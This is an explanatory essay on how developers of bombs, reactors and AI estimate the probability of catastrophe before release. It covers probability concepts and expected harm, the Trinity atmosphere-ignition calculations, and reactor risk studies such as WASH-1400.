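# How developers of new technologies estimate the chance of catastrophe before release

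## What it means to put a probability on something that has never happened

Before anyone first uses a new bomb, reactor, spacecraft or artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone has to judge how likely it is to fail catastrophically, meaning that it does very large or irreversible harm. The developer usually has no record of past failures to count, as a car insurer does with crashes, so the judgement has to rest on physical theory, partial tests, the history of older machines or the opinions of specialists. The result may be a number or only a word such as "negligible". Physicists, engineers and regulators have been making these estimates since the 1940s, and they still disagree about what the numbers mean and how to use them.

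Nine cases show how the practice developed. In the 1940s physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Later cases involve nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and private spacecraft, particle colliders, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and passenger aircraft, including the Boeing 737 MAX. The most recent are the risk reports of the AI developer Anthropic, researchers' proposals to put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe, and the laws that specify what AI companies must assess.

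### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" has two meanings. A frequency is the share of many repeated trials in which something happens, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given what they know, that something is true or will happen. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) accepted both ideas and used a lottery to connect them. Suppose you are blindfolded and draw one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using 0.632 to represent your confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. The draw can be repeated, but the scale it sets also works for events that happen only once. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow's race is as confident of that as they would be of drawing 632 or lower.

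Before the first atomic explosion, physicists considered whether it could set the air on fire. The laws of physics either allowed that reaction or did not, so the result would be the same in every identical test. Any probability the physicists gave could only measure their own remaining doubt. That probability could change when somebody checked the calculation, even if nothing about the bomb had changed.

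For a machine that runs for years, probability involves both a frequency and a degree of belief about that frequency. A type of reactor has some long-run frequency of serious accidents, but nobody knows it when the first one starts up. An analyst might be 50% confident that it is below one accident in 100,000 years of operation, and 90% confident that it is below one in 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to present this whole spread, because a single figure doesn't show how unsure they are. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probabilities. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but specialists start from different evidence and weigh shared evidence differently, so it matters whose degree of belief a published number is.

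### Best estimates and bounds

A best estimate is the analyst's most reasonable single guess at the true probability. An upper bound is a figure that, according to some argument, the true probability does not exceed. Suppose a rocket engine fires 300 times without failing. If its chance of failure were 1 in 100 per firing, it would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the tests are fairly good evidence that the chance is lower than 1 in 100. But they do not show how much lower, and it could be 1 in 500 or 1 in a million.

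In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) examined the safety arguments for a particle collider and stressed that their bounds on the risk were fully compatible with a true risk of zero. He still advised reading any bound pessimistically, by asking whether you would go ahead if you knew that the true risk was as high as the bound. If the answer is no, the case for safety needs arguments beyond the bound.

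Some calculations unintentionally give only a lower bound on the risk. If there are twenty routes to disaster and an analyst includes only five, the total will be too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current methods for AI may have this flaw because they model only some scenarios. Such an estimate can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that the total risk is below some limit.

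### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. If an experiment has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 1 million, or 8,000. This is an average over imaginary repetitions of the experiment. In any single run, either no one dies, which is by far the likelier outcome, or everyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the use of "risk" to mean expected harm entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents.

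A group of physicists had put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth, and had described that bound as safe. Kent tested this claim by multiplying the bound by the world's population of about 6 billion, which gave up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that the collider would not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the physicists, had told *New Scientist* that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd".

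Some critics of using expected deaths (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the deaths it would cause) to guide decisions want more caution, and others want less. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this measure treats a rare disaster and a common small accident as the same whenever the products match. It equates the certain death of 8,000 people with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction, though few people would. Kent thought the measure was, if anything, too lenient. On the usual assumptions of risk analysis, losing many lives at once is at least as bad as losing the same number one by one, and extinction would also prevent all future lives, which he put very roughly at 10^17 (ten billion people per century for a billion years). Other critics complain that the measure leaves out the benefits of going ahead, and Kent conceded part of that point. The result also depends on a probability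 that is hard to establish. If the true chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in 1,000,000, the 8,000 expected deaths become 80,000, and for an event that has never happened there may be no way to tell which is right.

Tiny probabilities cause a further problem. If the harm is large enough, any chance above zero can make the product outweigh everything else, so a person who follows the sum strictly might make large sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme disaster by a minute amount. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the case for accepting that conclusion. Avoiding it is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these defects:

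- It is reckless, and recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain.
- It is timid, and allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, and denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Rejecting expected harm has a drawback too. The calculation seems most useful as a check on claims that a risk is "negligible", and much less trustworthy as the rule for deciding whether to run an experiment.

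### Where the numbers come from

Developers draw on five kinds of evidence, including physical theory and natural events that resemble the planned experiment. Physicists used theory when they studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, arguing that such a disaster would break well-tested laws. An argument like that can be very convincing without giving a probability, and there is always some chance that it contains a mistake. Natural events can also provide evidence. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, which limits how dangerous collisions inside a machine can be, to the extent that they resemble the natural ones.

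For complicated machines, engineers more often build a model from component failures. They break the disaster into smaller events whose rates they know better, such as a stuck valve or a dead pump, and combine these in diagrams called event trees and fault trees. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million only if the failures are unrelated, and a single flood could disable both. Ten parameters have 45 possible pairwise links, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume there are none.

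A model also omits whatever its builders failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the years of experience in which no such scenario had occurred. This method helps an industry with thousands of machine-years of experience but does little for a first launch.

Using the record of similar systems and tests comes closest to plain counting, but someone has to decide which systems are similar enough, and tests rarely run long enough to reveal very rare failures. Records also have gaps, and participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues worried that AI developers publicise good results and leave out failures. Experts use their judgement to fill the remaining gaps. The other four methods also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the theory, the comparison and the list of failures.

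### Expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for their probability judgements. They often answer with a distribution, including a middle value and a range. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

One common procedure for getting estimates from experts has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate risks from AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each expert received the same background material and independently wrote down initial estimates, with reasons. Working independently at first keeps one confident speaker from determining everyone else's estimates. The organisers collected the estimates and focused the group's discussion on the points of greatest disagreement. Each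 expert then gave a revised estimate, and the organisers combined the results.

Experts who go through such a procedure can still be overconfident, meaning that the ranges they give are too narrow. In the survey behind *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the true figure 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the true figures fell inside them. Non-experts did worse. Experts can also be prone to anchoring, which *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes as starting from a first approximation and staying too close to it. For example, an expert who has just heard "1 in 10,000" will probably not give an estimate of 1 in 10 million.

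Both faults are easier to correct in people who regularly learn how their forecasts turned out. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but forecasters of rare catastrophes almost never do. If one expert gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 100,000, both will probably look right for decades, because both expect no catastrophe in any given year. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about AI risk models. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but only the catastrophes that an AI risk model is meant to prevent could confirm it.

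Discussion does not reliably produce agreement either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, who answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They still differed sharply over how probable catastrophic outcomes were, which an average of their answers would conceal.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

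Even a good estimate of risk does not settle whether to release a technology. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A sensible person takes a risk only for some benefit, and refuses it if the same benefit is available more safely. Estimating a risk is a factual task for people who understand the technology, but accepting it is a choice about values, which engineers have no better claim to make than the people who would bear the harm.

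Regulators often decide beforehand by setting a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may release or operate the technology. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. The usual rule for risks between two such levels is to make them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

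Setting a limit on risk before making the estimate makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that an uncomfortable figure is acceptable. Kent found no such limit in the collider debate, where the scientists whom the laboratories consulted applied their own standards. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit can also tempt a company to lower its estimate to meet it. Partly for that reason, and partly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable, they advised that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI without dictating them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers typically define thresholds by what a model can do instead, and use that ability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

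### What the developer knows and what it stands to gain

The organisation that builds a technology usually knows the most about it, because its staff have the designs, the test results and the record of what went wrong during development. It also gains revenue, prestige or military advantage from release, and loses from delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. It describes pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or to approve a model early so that it meets its release date. This conflict can affect an estimate even if nobody lies. Close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and an analyst choosing one value from a plausible range can always find a respectable reason to pick a lower one.

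An outside reviewer can bring expertise that the developer lacks, test assumptions that insiders have stopped noticing, and compare one developer with another. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems in AI models, which the developers addressed before release. Such review works only if the reviewer is truly independent. Kent wanted catastrophe debates to involve experts with no stake in the experiment, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it.

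Outside reviewers often see only what the developer chooses to show them, so their judgement, though independent, can be worse than that of a biased developer who has all the evidence. Some of the workshop's participants proposed that the developer make the first estimate and be required to justify it, and that outside evaluators with their own information try to find what is wrong with it.

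## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to judge its dangers without outside reviewers, because their project was secret. One possible danger was that the explosion would heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction that spread through the atmosphere and killed everyone. Several of the physicists had concluded that this would not happen by the time of the first test, codenamed Trinity. They set off the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the air did not ignite. Popular accounts are often wrong about when the physicists did the calculations and whether the calculations gave a probability.

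### The summer of 1942

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They were planning a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller was more interested in using its heat to make light nuclei fuse, which also releases energy, and he wondered whether the same could happen in air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other nuclei and release energy. That energy might heat the neighbouring air enough to keep the process going.

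Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled what happened next. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and left to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react even though their positive charges repel each other. He found it "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned.

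Compton seems to have kept worrying. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how he and Oppenheimer discussed the matter at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later wrote that they had decided more experiments were needed to be sure. Bethe thought the story survived because Compton had never seen the calculations.

### What the physicists had calculated before the test

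The main surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) places it six months before the test, which would make it the safety case for the test. Jason Matheny, as director of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, made the opposite mistake when he told Axios that physicists did the calculations only after Trinity.

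The best evidence of earlier work is *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, written in 1946 and 1947. Hawkins, who covered the war years, reported that scientists gave the question "the most careful attention" early in the project. They looked at light elements in the atmosphere and the Earth's crust, and found that nitrogen reacting with nitrogen would be the easiest reaction to start. Even at the highest reaction rates that theory allowed, hot air would lose energy faster than it produced it. At about 100 times the temperature they thought a fusion bomb needed to ignite, the losses were still 60 times the gains.

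Teller also mentioned the earlier work in an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi. He wrote that there was not the remotest possibility of a fusion bomb igniting the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts. He was trying to reassure people about the fusion bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. But he wrote the letter only three months after the test, and he took for granted that the physicists had reached a conclusion beforehand. Bethe also remembered Teller assigning the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and later references mention an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller.

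The physicists almost certainly did a serious calculation before July 1945, though its details may have differed from those in LA-602. The estimated energy losses had some experimental support. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret wartime work at a particle accelerator at Notre Dame that confirmed Compton's estimates. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible.

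Few of those present at the Trinity test seem to have feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would, which Bethe saw as a way to relieve the tension. Bethe was worrying about whether a component he had helped design would work. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, first thought the atmosphere had ignited, because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

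### How LA-602 works

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared how fast nitrogen reactions would release energy with how fast hot air would radiate it away, over a range of temperatures. They gave temperatures in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a unit of particle energy, where 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees Celsius.

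They first estimated the energy gained. Where data were missing, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The authors assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the energy from the most energetic outcome they thought likely, which produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus.

They also needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. They assumed that every contact led to a reaction, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres). Air contains about 4 × 10^19 nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, so on this assumption a nucleus would travel 1 / (4 × 10^19 × 2 × 10^-24) centimetres, or about 125 metres, before reacting. Faster nuclei cover that distance sooner and so release more energy per second.

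This calculation has two versions. The more pessimistic one keeps the cross section at 2 barns for all energies, which ignores the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. The other reduces the cross section at low energies, using the physicist George Gamow's formula for the chance that a nucleus gets through the repulsion.

Next they looked for other reactions that might add energy. A bomb over the sea could raise clouds of steam, and the hydrogen in the steam could react with nitrogen. The products of the first reactions could also strike fresh nitrogen nuclei. Some of these reactions had been measured, and their cross sections peaked at around an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns already assumed for nitrogen. They concluded that such reactions could not add much energy.

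The energy losses come mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and these electrons give off X-rays when they are deflected by nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. A very large ball of hot air might trap its own radiation, but that would not sustain the reactions either, because filling the space with radiation at such a temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could supply.

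The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire dies out. They found that it was above 1 at every temperature but shrank quickly as the air got hotter, because the gains grew faster than the losses. The official history gives a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. According to the abstract of LA-602, which Wiescher quotes, it falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which the authors called "disquieting".

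A factor of 1.6 leaves much less room for error than a factor of 60, because it disappears if nitrogen reacts 1.6 times as readily as assumed. Since the calculation already used pessimistic values, the true margin was probably larger, and experiments in the 1950s supported this. Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the nitrogen reaction and found it less likely than the geometric cross section implied, as Wiescher and Langanke report. For security reasons, nobody told Zucker directly why the government wanted the data.

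The next question was whether a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV. If the heated region is too small, the reaction products fly out of it and deposit their energy in cold air. The calculation used a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres, which holds roughly 775,000 cubic metres of air. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy of well over a million kilograms of fissile material, even if every nucleus split and all the energy went into the air. The real requirement would be far higher, because most of a fission bomb's energy would leave as radiation. By comparison, Serber's early estimate of the plutonium needed for a chain reaction was 5 kilograms.

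A fusion bomb worried them more, because burning deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) radiates less and so leaves more energy to heat the air. But according to the abstract, even a fusion bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres (a cube 10 metres on each side). Trinity fell far short of these conditions. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, whereas 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

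For bombs big enough to reach the dangerous region, the calculation included one more energy loss. X-rays escape from a small ball of hot air, but in a large ball many of them hit electrons on the way out. In these collisions, known as Compton scattering, the X-rays on average take energy from the hot electrons, so the air cools faster. This effect was estimated to become important once the burning had advanced roughly 100 metres, a very short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

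The abstract of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that Compton scattering makes a chain reaction in air "impossible". The authors were more cautious on the last page, where they wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread but left open a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that the shock and radioactivity from a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe. They called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

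Assuming the worst value for every unknown is a good way to produce an upper bound, and it suited a problem with so few measurements. But it protects only against wrong values for the processes in the calculation, not against omitting a process, which is one form of what later writers on risk call argument failure.

### Three in a million

LA-602 contains no probability of ignition. The most commonly quoted figure, "three in a million", comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck reports Compton saying he would not go ahead if calculation showed that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. Buck adds that the figure came out slightly lower, so the project continued.

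Compton's number, then, was the highest risk at which the project would go ahead, now called a risk threshold. Buck's next sentence does imply that someone had calculated a probability just under that limit, but no surviving calculation yields one. The physicists compared energy gains with energy losses, and nobody can convert a safety factor of 60 or 1.6 into a probability without estimating how likely the inputs are to be wrong. A result just below the limit would also be a strange coincidence. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

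In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, cited Compton's number as the probability that the bomb makers had accepted. Horgan's addendum to the Bethe interview gives it as "one in three million", which is one-ninth of the original figure. The "Compton constant", a proposed measure of the risk from advanced AI, has since been named after Compton because of this number.

A threshold of three in a million is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it would have allowed up to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, that remark conflicts with the threshold because it rules out any risk at all.

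Bethe rejected the idea of giving a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in reply to Dudley. He was right about the physics, and for a bomb the size of Trinity the margin was enormous. But in 1945 a probability could still have expressed the physicists' remaining doubt. One reason for that doubt was an error Bethe himself recalled. In 1942 the group thought that a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but they later found that this would be very difficult. The correction happened to be reassuring, since deuterium burns far more readily than nitrogen.

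### Later objections and the answer of 1979

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, who would win that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe because he worried that an underwater explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but his objection did not depend on any particular reaction. He argued that even the best minds cannot imagine everything that might happen when they push far into new territory. He wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared that the public might turn against science as a whole if it later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

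Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, on 13 March 1946. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Bethe explaining why neither air nor water could explode. The letter may also have prompted LA-602, which followed five months later, but that is a guess based on the timing. The tests went ahead that summer. The admiral in charge, William Blandy, said he was not "an atomic playboy", as Wiescher recounts, and assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water.

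Bridgman's point is hard to answer with more calculation. But as a general rule, it would forbid almost every new experiment, since nobody can list all the unknown ways one might go wrong. It is strongest when the possible harm is unlimited and the experiment can wait, and the Bikini tests could have waited more easily than a wartime bomb.

The question came back in November 1975, when the *Bulletin* published Dudley's article "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Dudley described a runaway reaction that burned the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and wanted someone to redo the old calculations on a modern computer. In his 1976 reply, Bethe said he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to support it with a reason that was not true. Dudley accepted some of the criticism and suggested further ways the oceans might burn. The *Bulletin*'s editor ended the exchange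 by pointing out that ordinary hydrogen fuses only under conditions like those inside the Sun.

The US Department of Energy also asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, to look at Dudley's claims. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, wrote in a classified reply quoted by Inside Science that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown such a reaction to be completely impossible. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller analysis in *Physical Review A*. They worked out the general conditions under which a nuclear detonation could travel indefinitely through a layer of gas or liquid, and concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could meet them "under any circumstances".

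Weaver and Wood also found that an ocean could sustain a detonation if it had about 20 times as much deuterium as the real one, or one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms instead of one for every 6,000. Even then, starting the detonation would take a bomb of 20 million megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, and about a billion times that of Trinity. Their result came 34 years too late to inform the decision at Trinity, but it is much stronger evidence than a low safety factor with unmeasured inputs, because it shows how far the real world is from the dangerous conditions.

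### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a fusion bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 6 megatons, but it produced about 14, according to press reports of the time cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Later accounts put the yield at 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

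The designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. They knew that neutrons would turn the lighter one, lithium-6, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. They expected the heavier one, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing, but very fast neutrons broke it apart as well, producing more tritium and a much larger explosion.

These were specialists from the laboratory that had produced LA-602, and by 1954 they had far better data and computers. But they were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately assumed the worst. The Bravo prediction was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. If LA-602 had underestimated the nitrogen reaction by that much, the error would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6 but been well within one of 60.

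## Nuclear reactors and the invention of probabilistic risk assessment

In the 1950s, the American Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was trying to start a civilian nuclear power industry. Congress had opened reactors to private companies in 1954, but the companies hesitated because no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor might have. Insurers price a risk from its history, and commercial reactors had none. Over the next two decades, attempts to estimate the risk without that history produced probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a catastrophe into chains of smaller events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities.

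### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 Congress was considering a bill to limit what a company would owe after a reactor accident. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much damage an accident could do, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated it. The resulting Atomic Energy Commission report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, is usually called WASH-740.

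The Brookhaven scientists assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, they placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city. In their worst case, the cooling water escaped, and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material) failed. They calculated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries, $7 billion in property damage, and contamination of up to 150,000 square miles, roughly the area of Montana.

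The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air had also assumed the worst, and they still found a margin of safety. Brookhaven's worst case was a disaster, so the argument for building reactors depended on how unlikely it was. The AEC had no calculation of that probability, only a poll of experts, whose answers were around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC called this probability "exceedingly low" but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

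Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Operators had to buy all the insurance the private market offered, which was $60 million, and the government would add up to $500 million. Nobody owed victims anything beyond that $560 million, which was only 8% of the $7 billion in damage in Brookhaven's worst case. An insurer may reasonably refuse a risk that it cannot estimate and that could bankrupt it in one day, so critics aren't quite right when they argue, as they have ever since, that insurers would have covered the risk if it were really one in a million. But the act did remove one outside check on the AEC's optimism, because nobody had to risk $7 billion on the one-in-a-million estimate.

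Reactors soon grew much larger. A 1965 update of WASH-740, which the AEC did not publish at the time, raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. No one had yet calculated the probability of such an accident.

In the meantime, regulators used an approach they call deterministic. They listed possible accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and required each plant to have equipment that could cope with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, described the approach this way in a 1995 policy statement. It doesn't require estimating how often accidents happen, but a plant can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to an accident that isn't on the list.

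### How the Reactor Safety Study built its estimate

In the summer of 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study to estimate the missing probabilities. Sixty people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is also known as WASH-1400. The AEC had sponsored the work, housed it at its headquarters and supplied about ten of the staff, so the study was less independent than its foreword suggested.

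At the time, American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. This was weak evidence that melts were rare, because even if they happened once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200. Rasmussen's team therefore estimated the risk from data on more common failures, using techniques that the Department of Defense and NASA had developed over the previous decade.

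The team started from the fact that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactive material only if the fuel in its core melts. Even after the nuclear chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, so the core still needs cooling. A core could melt after a leak of cooling water or another problem that forced the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. In nearly every case, though, several cooling systems would also have to fail.

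An event tree lays out what could follow a mishap such as a broken cooling pipe. At the first branch, the plant either has electric power or does not. At the next, the emergency pumps either deliver water or fail. Later branches cover the systems that trap radioactive material and the containment building. Each path from the break to the end of the tree is one possible accident. To estimate how often it would happen, an analyst multiplies the frequency of the break by the probability of each outcome along the path.

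Some of those probabilities were unknown, because nobody had records of whole emergency cooling systems failing. The team estimated these using fault trees, which start from a failure and work backwards to its causes. Emergency cooling might fail because the water tank is empty, a valve in a shared pipe is stuck, or both pumps have failed. An analyst adds the probabilities of alternative causes (a good approximation when they are small) and multiplies those of causes that must occur together. The tree ends in failures common enough to be counted, such as a pump not starting, and in estimates of how often workers make mistakes.

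Finally, the team calculated how each release of radioactive material would affect people nearby. They combined different release sizes with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 cases. The AEC's regulatory staff called the 1974 draft a significant breakthrough, but thought its accident probabilities were generally too high and that it left out some accidents it should have covered.

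### Safeguards that fail together

Related failures can make these multiplied probabilities badly wrong. Suppose a mishap occurs once in 100 years, and two emergency pumps each fail to start 1 time in 1,000. The core is in danger only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), so a mishap with no working pump happens about once in 100 million years.

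Now suppose that 5% of pump failures come from a cause that disables both pumps at once, such as a flood or a maintenance worker who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of such a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The other 95% of failures are still independent, and the chance that both pumps fail separately is 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. The total is 0.0000509. At one mishap every 100 years, that gives about 5.1 double failures in 10 million years, about 50 times as many as before.

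Adding a third pump hardly helps if the shared cause disables that one too:

| | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | Once in 100 million years | Once in 100 billion years |
| 5% of failures share a cause | Once in 2 million years | Once in 2 million years |

When one cause can disable several safeguards at once (a common-cause failure), nearly all the risk comes from the 5%, which is also the hardest number to measure. An engineer who relied on the top row would wrongly think the third pump had made the plant 1,000 times safer.

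In March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 came out, a candle that workers were using to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those serving several of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators used equipment that was not meant for emergencies to keep the core covered with water.

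Rasmussen's team knew about the problem and devoted part of an appendix to it. Where they lacked data on shared causes, they calculated the chance of a joint failure in two ways, first as if the components were independent and then as if they always failed together. They took a middle value, the square root of the product of the two results. For the pumps above, that would give about 0.00003, which is close to the 0.00005 from the 5% assumption. The compromise is sensible, but there is no physical reason why the true value for pumps should lie in the middle.

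### One in 20,000, and the comparison with meteorites

The team combined all the accident sequences and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the United States would be 1 in 200 each year. The per-reactor estimate was 50 times higher than the experts' guess in WASH-740, although the experts had been asked about a much worse accident. The study estimated that most melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold in most of the radioactive material or release it slowly.

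| Outcome | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
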